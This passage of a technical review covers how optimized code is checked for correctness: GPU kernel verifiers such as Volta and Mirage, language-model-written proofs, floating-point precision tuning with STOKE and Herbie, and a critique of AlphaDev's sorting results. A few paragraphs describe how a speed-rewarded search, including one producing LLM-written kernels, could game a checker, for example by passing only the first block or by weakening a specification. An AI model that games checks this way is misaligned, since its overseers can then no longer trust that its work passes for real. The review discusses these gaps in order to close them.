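| Matrix multiplication from the TileLang compiler, 3 sizes | All equivalent | 4–79 s |

The convolution kernel went through 13 rounds of optimization and ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's. While checking it, Driscoll and colleagues found that current GPUs may return zeros when a thread reads past the end of a shared array, so tests don't crash. NVIDIA's checking tool can miss this error, but Volta reports it.

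Volta handles tensor-core instructions and barriers within a warp, but the number of threads, the size of every tensor, every memory address and the outcome of every branch must be known in advance. That rules out sorting and selecting the largest values, where branches depend on the data. Volta also doesn't support atomics, asynchronous copying, square roots (which many normalization layers need), or optimizations that redistribute work between blocks. Driscoll and colleagues cite a survey of 2,770 GPU programs, 59.5% of which had memory accesses that didn't depend on the data or on branches.

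A search for speed could exploit some of Volta's simplifications. For example, Volta assumes that converting a number to a different precision doesn't change its value, so it would accept a kernel that computes in 16 bits and converts the result back. This was the most common exploit in SOL-ExecBench.

In the published tests, Volta also compared only the first block of each kernel, on the assumption that the other blocks behaved the same way. A kernel that did its work in the first block and stopped immediately in all the others would have passed. Checking every block would prevent this. The convolution has about 2,400 blocks, so at 46 seconds each the full check would take about 30 hours of processor time, though many machines could share the work.

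### Random tests in finite fields

A superoptimizer can't spend minutes checking each of thousands of candidates. Mirage (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) instead runs random tests in a kind of arithmetic where wrong formulas rarely pass. It searches for ways to combine tensor operations into new GPU kernels, taking up to four hours per program. On six components of neural networks, its kernels ran 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as the best existing ones.

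The tests use whole numbers modulo a prime p, which form a finite field. With p = 227, the numbers run from 0 to 226 and then start again. Nothing is rounded, so a sum is the same in any order. Division also works. For example, half of 1 is 114, because 2 × 114 = 228, which wraps round to 1.

Suppose the target computes (x + y)² and a faulty rewrite computes x² + y². They differ by 2xy, which is zero only if x or y is zero. This happens for 453 of the 51,529 possible pairs, so a random test misses the fault 0.9% of the time. More generally, a nonzero polynomial of degree d is zero for at most a fraction d/p of inputs.

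Exponentials are harder because e has no direct counterpart in a finite field. Mirage replaces e^x with ω^x, where ω is a whole number. The replacement must satisfy ω^(x+y) = ω^x · ω^y. For example, the powers of 2 modulo 7 repeat every three steps (2, 4, 1), so their exponents must be calculated modulo 3 rather than 7. Mirage therefore uses a second prime, q, that divides p − 1. It keeps two versions of every number, one modulo p for ordinary arithmetic and one modulo q for exponents. An exponential produces only the version modulo p, so its result can't be used in another exponent.

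This limits the tests to what Wu and colleagues call LAX programs, which may contain division, operations such as matrix multiplication, and at most one exponential on any path from input to output. These programs include attention but not ReLU.

Li and Wu (2025), in *Identity Testing for Circuits with Exponentiation Gates*, derive a limit on the chance of a false accept. Take the difference between two formulas, and suppose it has k terms with distinct exponents and polynomials of degree at most d. Once the test picks random inputs, the difference becomes

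`β₁·ω^α₁ + β₂·ω^α₂ + ... + βₖ·ω^αₖ   (mod p)`

The chance that some β is zero, that two of the α coincide, or that an exponent requires division by zero is at most about 3dk²/q. Otherwise, a random choice of ω makes the sum zero with a probability of at most q^(−1/(k−1)). A wrong program therefore passes one test with a probability of at most about

`q^(−1/(k−1)) + 3dk²/q`

When k is large, the first part is close to 1, so one test guarantees little. Wu and colleagues use a simpler limit of roughly 1 − 1/k per test. The chance of passing t independent tests is then at most (1 − 1/k)^t, which is less than e^(−t/k), so k · ln(1/δ) tests reduce it to δ. For k = 10, reducing the chance of error to one in a million takes about 140 tests.

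Mirage ran a single test, with p = 227 and q = 113, to keep the search fast. The theorem requires dk⁴ to be less than q, so with these primes it covers at most three terms. That excludes even a softmax of four numbers, which has four exponentials in its denominator. Wu and colleagues had seen no false accepts in practice and planned to add a stricter check for the final program.

The single test is stronger than the theorem suggests when an error affects many outputs, because Mirage compares all of them. An error in only one output might have roughly a 1 in 227 chance of passing. Among 1,000 candidates with such errors, about four would pass, and the search could choose one of them if that candidate was fast. An output that is wrong by an exact multiple of 227 would always pass.

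Driscoll and colleagues object that this method is not provably sound, which is fair for the settings that Mirage used. Li and Wu prove that the chance of error becomes small with larger primes and repeated tests, but their argument that a single test is enough depends on an unproved conjecture.

The tests also check only the formula. After they pass, Mirage generates the GPU code and inserts the barriers, so a mistake at that stage could still cause a race or misuse a tensor core. LAX programs have no data-dependent branches or atomics. Neither the tests nor Volta's proofs account for rounding.

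### Language models that write the proofs

Language models can write kernels outside these restricted classes, but they can also help prove those kernels correct. Chatterjee and colleagues' system, ProofWright, has a model add annotations stating which thread may access which memory. VerCors, an existing verifier, then checks the annotations, and the proof fails if any are wrong. Each memory location has a total permission of 1. A thread needs all of it to write but only a fraction to read, so no thread can write to a location while another has access to it.

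On the simplest level of KernelBench, ProofWright proved that 74% of the kernels had no races or illegal memory accesses, but it proved equivalence for only 14%. The equivalence proofs cover kernels that treat each element separately, and use another proof checker, Rocq. Verification took about three minutes per kernel on average. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest reserving verification for promising candidates that have passed ordinary tests.

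More recent systems use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *LARK* (2026) describes agents that write Lean proofs showing that low-level kernels match a PyTorch reference. The paper also reports checking its description of the GPU against real hardware.

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) describes a compiler that translates a limited part of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs, into Lean. A trusted specification defines the required outputs, so the model can't weaken the requirements to make its kernel pass. As with loops, a proof may fail only because the solver lacks a fact it needs, so the failure alone doesn't show whether the model should change the kernel or the proof.

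## Trading accuracy for speed in floating-point code

Floating-point addition is not associative on ordinary processors either, and reordering a sum can change its result completely. A double, the usual 64-bit floating-point number, has 53 significant bits, so doubles near 10¹⁶ are 2 apart. Adding 10¹⁶ and −10¹⁶ and then 1 gives 1, but adding −10¹⁶ and 1 first and then 10¹⁶ gives 0, because −10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to −10¹⁶.

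The gap between neighboring floating-point numbers is one unit in the last place, or ULP. It grows with the numbers, from about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ just above 1 to 2 near 10¹⁶. A single addition, multiplication or division is normally off by at most half a ULP. Reordering operations often adds little more error than that. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is one ULP higher than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3).

### Exact results or fast-math

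If a rewrite must match the target bit for bit, an optimizer can't vectorize a sum, because that changes the order of the additions. It can't use a fused multiply-add, which computes x × y + z with one rounding instead of two. It also can't replace a division with multiplication by an approximate reciprocal. *Target-Aware Implementation of Real Expressions* (Saiki, Ponce and colleagues, 2024) estimates that using the reciprocal saves about 4 of a division's 11 cycles on x86. However, the reciprocal instruction guarantees only about 11 of the 24 bits of precision in a 32-bit number.

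The gcc option `-ffast-math` permits all three changes. The compiler may reorder arithmetic as if the numbers were real, and may assume that infinities and NaN ("not a number", the result of 0/0) never occur. The option sets no limit on the resulting error, so it could turn the 1 in the first example into a 0. It can also delete code that someone wrote to control rounding. Kahan summation, for instance, repeats these steps for each number in a list:

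```
y = x[i] - c;
t = s + y;
c = (t - s) - y;
s = t;
```

Here s is the running total and c is the rounding error from the latest addition, which the next pass subtracts. In real arithmetic c is always 0, so the compiler may remove it and leave a plain sum, which takes one operation per number instead of four.

Saiki and colleagues compiled 547 short formulas with Clang and found that fast-math made them faster with little effect on average accuracy. But many of the formulas were already inaccurate, and a single program can lose all its accuracy even when the average barely changes. Verified compilers are more careful. Icing applies fast-math changes only where it can prove them safe, and *Towards Verified Compilation of Floating-point Optimization in Scientific Computing Programs* (2025) describes similar machine-checked proofs for LLVM.

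### STOKE with an error allowance

Schkufza and colleagues extended STOKE in 2014 so that users could choose how much error to allow. Their paper was *Stochastic Optimization of Floating-Point Programs with Tunable Precision*. The original cost counted wrong bits, which suits floating-point results badly. The number 1 and the largest double below it are one ULP apart, yet 53 of their 64 bits differ. The new version measures the distance in ULPs and ignores any error up to the allowance, η:

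`penalty = max(0, distance in ULPs − η)`

With η = 5, a result 3 ULPs from the target's adds nothing to the cost, and one 12 ULPs away adds 7. The rest of the search works as before, but STOKE can now remove calculations that affect only the digits the user doesn't need.

Solvers of the time could rarely prove that such a rewrite stayed within η on every input. Schkufza and colleagues therefore used a second random search to look for the input with the largest error. This search keeps both programs fixed and changes the input slightly at each step. It uses the same kind of acceptance rule as the main search, but favors larger errors. It stops when its early and late samples look alike under a statistical test. If the largest error found exceeds η, STOKE rejects the rewrite.

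The guarantee is asymptotic, so the search is certain to find the true maximum error only if it runs forever. After a finite run, the largest error found is a lower bound on the true maximum, but a user needs an upper bound. Schkufza and colleagues claimed strong evidence of correctness rather than proof. The evidence is strongest when the error rises smoothly toward its peak, as it often does when a rewrite drops the last terms of a polynomial. If the error occurs only at a few isolated inputs, the results at other inputs don't guide the search toward them.

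The method produced reduced-precision versions of routines from Intel's hand-written numeric library that ran up to 6 times faster. Whole programs gained less, with speedups of over 30% on a ray tracer and a direct numerical simulation, both of which could tolerate less precision in their inner calculations.

### A signum that is wrong at zero

In a bachelor's dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating Stochastic Floating-Point Superoptimization with STOKE* (2022), Schaap tried the floating-point version of STOKE on three small C programs. Schaap generated tests and ran the optimizer five times for each program.

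The first was a floating-point version of Massalin's signum. STOKE found a rewrite in all five runs, but every rewrite was wrong at zero, where one returned −1 and the other four returned 1 instead of 0. The rewrites were not significantly faster or slower than gcc's version.

Random tests would almost never catch this. Only two of the 2⁶⁴ bit patterns represent zero (positive and negative zero), so 32 tests drawn uniformly at random have about a 1 in 290 quadrillion chance of including either. Massalin's hand-picked tests included 0.

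The second program added up evenly spaced values between two limits. STOKE found a rewrite in only one of the five runs, and that rewrite could loop forever. Judging by the printed code, this is because the loop, once entered, ends only if the requested number of steps is exactly 1, so it never ends for 2 or more. Schaap gives a more complicated explanation, that a floating-point addition may leave a number unchanged. With one step, the rewrite returns twice the right answer. It is reliable only when the number of steps is zero or negative, because both programs then skip the loop and return 0.

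Such a program may have passed because of how the tests were generated. About half of all random 32-bit integers are zero or negative, and most of the positive ones are very large. Schaap suspects that STOKE treats a very long loop as infinite and can't produce a test from it. If so, nearly all the surviving tests would have skipped the loop. That would not explain why the other four runs found nothing.

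Only the third program, which searches for a root of a cubic polynomial, became faster, by about 1%. It was still much slower than gcc's output with `-ffast-math`. Raising the allowed error to 30 ULPs appeared to slow it down, which Schaap attributes to a change in measuring conditions between the first and second days.

Three programs are too few to judge STOKE in general, and two of them contained loops, whereas the 2014 experiments mostly used loop-free code. Schaap also appears to have used only random tests, which Schaap's poster describes as STOKE's default, and not the search for the largest error. That search would probably have missed the signum fault too, because the error is zero everywhere except at a single point.

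A sampled check does support a limited claim. If a rewrite passes n independent random tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3/n of inputs drawn the same way. A million clean tests put the failure rate below about 3 in a million. They don't limit how large an error can be when it occurs, and they don't cover inputs that the generator can't produce. The signum and range sum failures were of these two kinds.

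### Proving a bound or sampling the error

Some tools calculate a limit that holds for every input in a stated range. The usual method gives each operation its own small unknown error. If x, y and z lie between 1 and 2, the computed value of x × y + z is

`(xy(1 + d₁) + z)(1 + d₂)`

where d₁ and d₂ are each at most u = 2⁻⁵³ in size. The first rounding contributes at most 4u, because xy is at most 4, and the second at most 6u, because the sum is at most 6. Ignoring the tiny product of the two, the total error is at most 10u, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵. No one has to run the program, but the calculation needs the input range. It is also pessimistic, since it assumes that both roundings are at their worst together.

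Precision tuning means choosing number formats for a calculation, and *Floating-point autotuning with customized precisions* (2026) describes its usual aim as the lowest precision that still satisfies an accuracy constraint. Rosa takes a formula over the real numbers, a range for its inputs and an error limit, then chooses formats that meet the limit and checks them with an SMT solver. FPTuner does a similar job with symbolic Taylor expansions, which track how each rounding error affects the result. Besides choosing formats, Daisy can rearrange the formula.

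Precimonious tunes precision by running the program. It lowers the precision of groups of variables, checks the output on the inputs provided, and splits a group when the error is too large. This works on large programs whose errors are too hard to bound, and the 2026 paper cites a study where this kind of search was effective on weather and climate models. As a preliminary step, *RAPTOR* (2025) runs chosen functions, files or whole programs at lower precision to test whether they tolerate it.

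Herbie rearranges formulas mainly to make them more accurate. It samples random inputs, compares each result with a correctly rounded one from a high-precision library, and rewrites the parts that cause the most error. For example, it turns √(x+1) − √x, which subtracts two nearly equal numbers when x is large, into 1 / (√(x+1) + √x).

| Tool | What it changes | How it checks the error | Inputs covered |
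|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Precision | SMT solver | The whole stated range |
| FPTuner | Precision | Symbolic Taylor expansions | The whole stated range |
| Daisy | Precision and formula | Rounding-error analysis | The whole stated range |
| Precimonious | Precision | Runs the program | The inputs it runs |
| Herbie | Formula and precision | Compares with correctly rounded results | Random samples |
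| STOKE | Machine instructions | Tests and a search for the largest error | The inputs it visits |

The tools in the first three rows suit a speed reward better, because an optimizer can't gain by moving its errors to untested inputs. However, they may reject a good program because their error bounds are pessimistic, and loops and branches make the bounds looser. Rounding can also make a program take the wrong branch of an `if`. *Automatic generation and verification of test-stable floating-point code* (2020) addresses this problem. As with exact rewrites, an optimizer can search using sampled inputs and then prove only the best candidate.

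### One expression worked through

PROJ, a widely used map-projection library, computes log((1 + x) / (1 − x)) in many places. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (Jonas Regehr, Briles and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster and more accurate version.

The original formula fails for small x. If x is 10⁻¹⁷, both 1 + x and 1 − x round to 1, so the program returns log(1) = 0 instead of 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Herbie measures error in bits, roughly the base-2 logarithm of the distance in ULPs, and gives this formula an average of 58.9 bits out of 64. The replacement is a polynomial from an old mathematics library:

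`2x + x·z·(L₁ + L₂z + ... + L₇z⁶)`, where z = x²

The new version's average error rounds to 0.000 bits, and it runs more than twice as fast as the original, with a measured time of 1.09 units instead of 2.44. It has more visible operations, using three multiplications and seven fused multiply-adds in place of an addition, a subtraction, a division and a logarithm, but it avoids the division and all the computation inside the logarithm.

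The average of 58.9 bits overstates the original's error in practice. Herbie samples doubles by their bit patterns, and about 95% of the doubles between −1 and 1 are smaller in magnitude than 2⁻⁵³, where the original fails. In PROJ, x is the eccentricity of the Earth times the sine of an angle, so it can be as large as 0.0818. At x = 0.05, the original is off by at most about 20 ULPs, or between four and five bits.

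The same sampling could hide a fault in the replacement. The polynomial is accurate only for x between −0.1716 and 0.1716. At x = 0.9 it gives about 2.871 instead of 2.944. Only about one in 390 of the doubles between −1 and 1 falls outside the accurate range, so these errors would barely change an average over random doubles.

An optimizer with an error allowance could go further and drop the polynomial's last terms. These are the results at x = 0.0818, the largest value PROJ needs:

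| Version | Operations | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 3 and a logarithm | Up to about 10 ULPs |
| Full polynomial | 10 | Under 1 ULP |
| Without the last term | 9 | Under 1 ULP |
| Without the last two terms | 8 | About 41 ULPs |

Dropping one term does not meaningfully reduce accuracy over PROJ's range, because the term is so small. Dropping two is acceptable only if the error allowance is at least 41 ULPs. If every test used x below 0.05 (latitudes below about 37 degrees), the eight-operation version would appear as accurate as the full one.

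### Speed-accuracy curves

Because there are many reasonable compromises between speed and accuracy, recent versions of Herbie return several programs instead of one. Each is the fastest Herbie found at its level of accuracy. Users can see how much accuracy they would lose for each gain in speed, then choose a program.

Herbie's simple cost model assumes that an operation is equally fast on every machine. In 2025, Saiki and colleagues presented a successor, Chassis, which takes a description of the available operations, with the speed and accuracy of each. It can therefore choose an approximate reciprocal on one machine and a special library function on another. On 547 benchmarks and nine targets (processors, languages and libraries), Chassis mostly achieved better trade-offs between speed and accuracy than Herbie. At equal accuracy, its programs were up to 2.0 times as fast as Herbie's for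 Python and 1.9 times as fast for a fast mathematics library from CERN, but only a few percent faster on targets limited to basic hardware instructions. On 19 benchmarks, Chassis failed to match the accuracy of Herbie's most accurate programs. It took about a minute per formula, while Clang took less than a second.

Jonas Regehr's team used Herbie, through a tool called GrowLibm, to find which new library functions would help an application most. People then wrote the functions, including the polynomial above. Based on estimated running times, the new functions improved Herbie's curves by up to 1.6 times for PROJ, 2 times for a library of fluid properties and 2.2 times for a spaceflight simulator. When the team compiled three of the functions into PROJ and timed five projections, one ran 5.1% faster, one 0.1% faster and one the same, while two ran 3.9% and 6.5% slower. The slower ones mostly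 used a function that takes more than twice as long as the formula it replaces but cuts the average error from 59.9 bits to 0.1, so a reward for speed alone would have favored the less accurate formula.

### What an error bound must state

A claim such as "within 5 ULPs" means little without the range of inputs. If the range is too wide, accuracy can require an enormous amount of computation. Regehr and colleagues' accurate version of cos(x / y) needed almost a million times as much computation as the direct formula, because the rounding error in the division can exceed a full period of the cosine when the quotient is huge. A user whose quotients are always small needs none of that extra work. Too narrow a range permits shortcuts that fail on inputs outside it. The bound also has to cover zero, infinities and NaN, which a numerical range tends to leave out.

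The choice of error measure matters most near zero. In doubles, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. The absolute error is negligible, but about 4.4 billion billion doubles lie between the two values, so the error would exceed any reasonable ULP limit. The polynomial's 41-ULP error is also small in practice, since it would move a point on a PROJ map by far less than a millimeter. Average error is a poor substitute for maximum error because a large failure on rare inputs hardly changes the average.

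A bound must also say which value the error is measured from. STOKE compares a rewrite with the target's output, while Herbie compares it with the exact answer. Schaap's range sum made 100 million additions, and their rounding errors could add up to tens of millions of ULPs. A formula without a loop,

`start × n + step × n(n − 1) / 2`

would be far faster and normally more accurate. Under a tight allowance measured from the target, STOKE would have to reject it for failing to reproduce the loop's errors.

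Errors can also grow as results pass from one function to the next. If a program computes y = 700 with an error of one ULP and then takes e^y, the result is off by at least 512 ULPs, even if the exponential is computed exactly. Limiting each function's error therefore doesn't guarantee the same limit for the whole program, which requires either working out how the errors combine or measuring the error in the final output. Errors can also build up over repeated optimization. If each round may differ from the previous version by 5 ULPs, ten rounds can drift 50 ULPs from the original, so the optimizer should compare each new version's output with the original program's output or the exact answer.

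## Judging AlphaDev's faster sorting routines

Sorting is unusual because a few tests can prove a program correct. Three 32-bit numbers can take about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations of values, but 13 tests are enough for a program that only compares and copies them. DeepMind relied on tests of this kind in AlphaDev, which searches for faster sorting routines by reinforcement learning. It learns from a numerical reward for the programs it builds. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reported that AlphaDev matched or beat the best human routines for lists of up to five numbers. Such short routines matter because methods like quicksort split a long list into smaller and smaller pieces and use a special routine for the smallest.

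### Building a program as a game

AlphaDev starts with an empty program and adds one x86 instruction at a time. Before each addition, it receives the program so far and the contents of memory and registers after running that program on the test inputs. To sort a fixed number of elements, it needs only three kinds of instruction: a copy, a comparison of two numbers, and a conditional move, which copies a number only if the last comparison had a certain result.

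AlphaDev chooses each instruction with an extension of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. A neural network suggests likely next instructions and predicts the reward the finished program will earn. AlphaDev uses these outputs to search a tree of possible continuations, then favors the instruction the search visited most often. The network learns to predict these visit counts during training, so later searches spend less time on poor choices.

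AlphaDev's reward has one part for correctness and one for speed. For correctness, AlphaDev runs the program on test inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. For speed, it either subtracts a penalty for each instruction or measures how long the program takes to run. Timing every candidate would be too slow, so the network has two outputs, called value heads, one predicting correctness and the other latency. The latency head learns from real measurements, but the search uses only its predictions, and AlphaDev timed fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. Mankowitz and colleagues found that two heads worked substantially better than one when they optimized for real latency.

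AlphaDev timed each program by taking the fifth percentile of 1,000 measurements, each covering 10,000 random inputs. It used a low percentile because most disturbances, such as cache misses, can only slow a program down. It ran the measurements on 10 machines during training and 100 for the final comparison. Extra machines reduce random noise, but they don't remove the effect of memory layout if they all run the same binary.

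### When 13 tests are a proof

A program that only compares and copies numbers handles 5, 9, 5 and 1, 2, 1 in the same way. Every comparison has the same result for both lists, so the program makes the same copies, and each output position receives the number from the same input position. If the program sorts 1, 2, 1, it therefore also sorts every other list in which the first and third numbers are equal and the second is larger. One test for each possible order then covers every input.

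Three numbers can be ordered in 13 ways if ties are allowed: six with no ties, six with exactly two equal numbers (three possible pairs, each smaller or larger than the third number), and one with all three equal. The main paper is vague about which tests AlphaDev used, but Mankowitz and colleagues state in their supplement that they computed the reward by testing programs on every order, including those with ties.

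Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, argue that the six orders without ties are enough, even when comparisons and conditional moves are separate instructions. This is not true in general. Here is the start of a program that sorts a, b and c with a spare register x:

```
x = c
if a < b:  x = a
if a > b:  x = b, then b = a
a = x
```

If a and b differ, this puts the smaller one in a and the larger one in b. Two ordinary conditional swaps, of b with c and then of a with b, finish the sort, so the program passes all six tests. But if a equals b, neither condition is true and x is still a copy of c, so the program turns 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2. It uses only the instructions that Ullrich and Hack allow, so testing such code requires all 13 tests. Six are enough if a program consists entirely of conditional swaps, because swapping two equal numbers changes nothing. Ullrich and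 Hack's printed example handles ties correctly, but it would be sensible to run any other program they found on the seven orders with ties.

The proof also requires that the program compare inputs only with other inputs. A leftover value in a register would act as a hidden constant, so AlphaDev's rule against reading uninitialized registers matters for correctness. Similarly, a routine for lists of varying length must not compare a list element with the length.

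The number of tests grows quickly with the length of the list:

| Numbers to sort | Lists of zeros and ones | Orders without ties | Orders with ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 75 |
| 5 | 32 | 120 | 541 |
| 8 | 256 | 40,320 | 545,835 |

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of conditional swaps. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every list of numbers, a theorem known as the zero-one principle. Mankowitz and colleagues show that the principle fails for code that compares and moves values in separate instructions. Their counterexample sorts all 16 four-item lists of zeros and ones but turns 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3, 4. It has 26 instructions, while AlphaDev's correct program for four numbers has 28. A reward for short code would therefore have favored the incorrect program if the tests had used only zeros and ones.

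They then proved that the principle holds again if, roughly, each conditional move involves only values within the range of the two numbers last compared. This restriction let them search for programs that sort up to eight numbers. The programs they found for six, seven and eight numbers were three, two and one instructions shorter, respectively, than the human versions.

Leaving out some of the input orders can let wrong programs through. When Ullrich and Hack gave a constraint solver only some of the 24 permutations of four numbers, it found a program in 23 minutes, but every program it produced before the time limit was wrong.

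Not all of AlphaDev's other tasks have such a proof. The VarInt format stores a number in groups of seven bits, and the eighth bit of each byte shows whether another byte follows. A VarInt decoder does arithmetic on its input, so testing each order isn't enough. AlphaDev's correctness reward used 80 inputs that cover common cases, but five bytes have about a trillion possible values, so a decoder could pass these tests and still mishandle a rare input.

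Hash functions, which turn data into short codes for fast lookup, differ from sorting routines because many outputs are acceptable as long as few inputs share a code. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports that AlphaDev made one hash function 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, and that Google's Abseil library adopted the result.

### Shorter programs and faster programs

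The human-written program for sorting three numbers makes three conditional swaps. Each swap takes four instructions (a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves), and loading and storing the numbers takes another six, for 18 in total. *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level* explains that programmers translate sorting networks into machine code systematically. AlphaDev saved an instruction by treating the comparisons and moves separately.

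For inputs A, B and C, the first swap ensures that B is no larger than C. The smallest number is therefore the minimum of A and B, but the other two swaps would compute the minimum of all three. AlphaDev's program compares A directly with B, which avoids a copy and reduces the total to 17 instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues call this the swap move.

The table shows AlphaDev's main results. "Sort" routines handle a fixed number of elements, and "VarSort" routines handle any number up to the given maximum. The length and latency results come from separate searches, so they may describe different programs.

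| Routine | AlphaDev's shortest program | Human program | Latency in the search for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort3 | 17 | 18 | – |
| Sort4 | 28 | 28 | – |
| Sort5 | 42 | 46 | – |
| VarSort3 | 21 | 33 | 3.9% lower |
| VarSort4 | 37 | 66 | 5.3% lower |
| VarSort5 | 63 | 115 | 5.8% lower |
| VarInt | 27 | 31 | 67% lower (3 times as fast) |

The human program for VarSort4 checks the length and calls a separate network for each case. AlphaDev found a different structure, which handles two elements separately but otherwise always sorts the first three, then inserts the fourth if there is one.

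The VarInt program has none of the human version's branches and merges two steps into one. For example, the number 300 takes two bytes, 172 and 2. The first byte is 44 plus 128, and the 128 is the bit that signals another byte. Adding −128 removes that bit, leaving 44, and sets a processor flag that records whether the bit was present. The decoder then calculates 2 × 128 + 44 = 300.

Program length was a good proxy for speed only when the code had no branches. In a sample of correct programs, the correlation between length and latency was at least 0.98 for fixed sorts, which have no branches. It fell to 0.65 for VarSort3, −0.02 for VarSort4 and −0.68 for VarSort5, where shorter programs tended to be slower. On a programming contest problem, AlphaDev's fastest program had 29 instructions and the human-written one had 13, but AlphaDev's took 12% less time because it replaced multiplications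 with additions and subtractions.

### What the 70% measures

Mankowitz and Michi announced improvements to LLVM's C++ library, libc++, of up to 70% for short sequences and about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000 elements. Both figures compare the library before and after DeepMind's change, not AlphaDev's programs with the human sorting networks in the table above. For unsigned 32-bit numbers, the changes in running time were:

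| Elements | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −55% | −51% | −60% |
| 4 | −64% | −58% | −70% |
| 5 | −71% | −61% | −70% |
| 16 | −9.1% | −4.6% | −2.7% |
| 1,024 | −2.8% | −2.6% | −0.7% |
| 262,144 | −1.0% | −1.7% | No significant change |

The 1.7% reduction is the best of three results for 32-bit integers. Across all nine combinations of processor and number type, sorting 262,144 elements took between 2.8% less time and 1.2% more, averaging about 1% less. The slowdown was for floating-point numbers on Skylake. For five elements, the largest reduction was 79%, so "up to 70%" slightly understates the best case.

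Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the gains to both the swap move and the removal of branches. The results for four elements suggest that removing branches produced most of the gain. AlphaDev saved no instructions there compared with the human network, and LLVM's four-element code, in a copy from June 2025, consists of ordinary conditional swaps. Yet running time fell by 57 to 75%. The old code used `if` statements, and a processor often guesses their outcome wrongly when the data is random, as it was in these benchmarks.

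People had already found this improvement. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015) used sorting networks to generate code that sorts the smallest pieces in quicksort. Counting comparisons and swaps predicted no real advantage, but the code was significantly faster because it used conditional moves and let the processor run instructions in parallel. In *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items*, Marianczuk (2019) found that such networks outperformed insertion sort, the usual choice for short lists, by at least 25% for every size from 2 to 16.

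Marianczuk also found much smaller gains inside quicksort, because the networks' longer code pushed quicksort's own code out of the processor's instruction cache. On machines with a larger instruction cache, the gain was 6.4%.

In *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks*, Gamal Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) added AlphaDev's networks to textbook merge sort and quicksort. On random lists, merge sort became at least 1.5 times as fast. Quicksort's best speedup was about 1.25 times, for 10,000 elements, and the gain shrank for longer lists. The baselines split lists down to single elements, so a good human-written routine for short lists would probably have helped too.

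One of their results is also hard to explain. They report that three networks alone, those for 6, 7 and 8 elements, made merge sort substantially faster on a list of 10,000. But halving such a list repeatedly gives pieces of 9 or 10 elements and then of 4 or 5, so by their published algorithm these networks would never run. Either the networks don't account for all of the speedup or the tested code differed from the published outline.

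### Is 17 the minimum?

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that a brute-force search had proved that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. The search had to cover about 10³² programs and took more than three days even with shortcuts. Neri (2023) responded with two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*.

Neri's first program has 14 instructions and a loop. It puts the first two numbers in order, and if the third is smaller than the second, it swaps those two and repeats. Neri expected the objection that DeepMind meant only programs without branches, so the second program has 15 instructions and no branches. It makes three comparisons, combines the results into a three-bit number, and uses a 24-byte table to look up where each input belongs.

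The claim as written is therefore false, but it is probably true for straight-line programs made only of copies, comparisons and conditional moves. Ullrich and Hack found that such programs need at least 11 instructions if the numbers start and end in registers. Three loads and three stores bring the total to 17. It is less clear exactly which programs DeepMind searched, because its published rules require a program to read each memory location only once and in order, but the published 17-instruction program breaks both rules.

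Neri gave no timings for the two short programs but timed a plain C++ version of the usual three swaps. In six tests with two compilers, it ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's program. It was faster even though recent versions of both compilers turned it into 18 instructions, more than AlphaDev's program has. Some of the difference may arise because DeepMind's program was inserted as assembly, which a compiler has to leave as it is, while it can adapt C++ to the surrounding code. Neri doesn't claim to have invented the C++ version and thinks someone had very likely written it before.

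### Enumerating the programs on a notebook

Ullrich and Hack showed that finding sorting programs doesn't require reinforcement learning. Their search tracks what a partial program does to every permutation of the input at once. Three numbers start in six possible arrangements, and a finished program reduces them all to one, the sorted order. The search tries the partial programs with the fewest remaining arrangements first. It merges programs that have the same effect on every permutation and drops any that can't finish within the allowed length. In its fastest setting, it also discards any partial program that leaves more arrangements than the best one that is an instruction shorter.

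| Numbers to sort | Ullrich and Hack | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 11 minutes | About 17.5 hours |

Ullrich and Hack ran their search on an ordinary laptop, while AlphaDev ran on a cluster of Google's AI processors. They took AlphaDev's times from DeepMind's paper because AlphaDev's full code wasn't public. Their search's fastest setting can discard some of the best programs, but a more cautious one found all 5,602 of the shortest programs for sorting three numbers in under a second. Many differed only in instruction order and register names. With the whole list, Ullrich and Hack could time every program and choose the fastest instead of relying on length.

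They also spent two weeks checking that no program with 19 instructions, not counting loads and stores, can sort four numbers. The minimum is therefore 20, or 28 with loads and stores, so AlphaDev could not have found a shorter program than the human one with these instructions. The lack of tests with ties doesn't weaken this result, since a program that fails on a permutation is wrong anyway. For five numbers, their estimate of about 33 appears to be one too high, because AlphaDev's program has 42 instructions, or 32 without loads and stores.

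General-purpose methods did much worse. A CEGIS search took 25 minutes for three numbers, and none of the existing tools that Ullrich and Hack tried could handle four. STOKE failed to find a correct program even for three. Ullrich and Hack's enumeration succeeded because they designed its shortcuts for sorting, so it wouldn't transfer directly to a task like VarInt.

### DeepMind's case for learning

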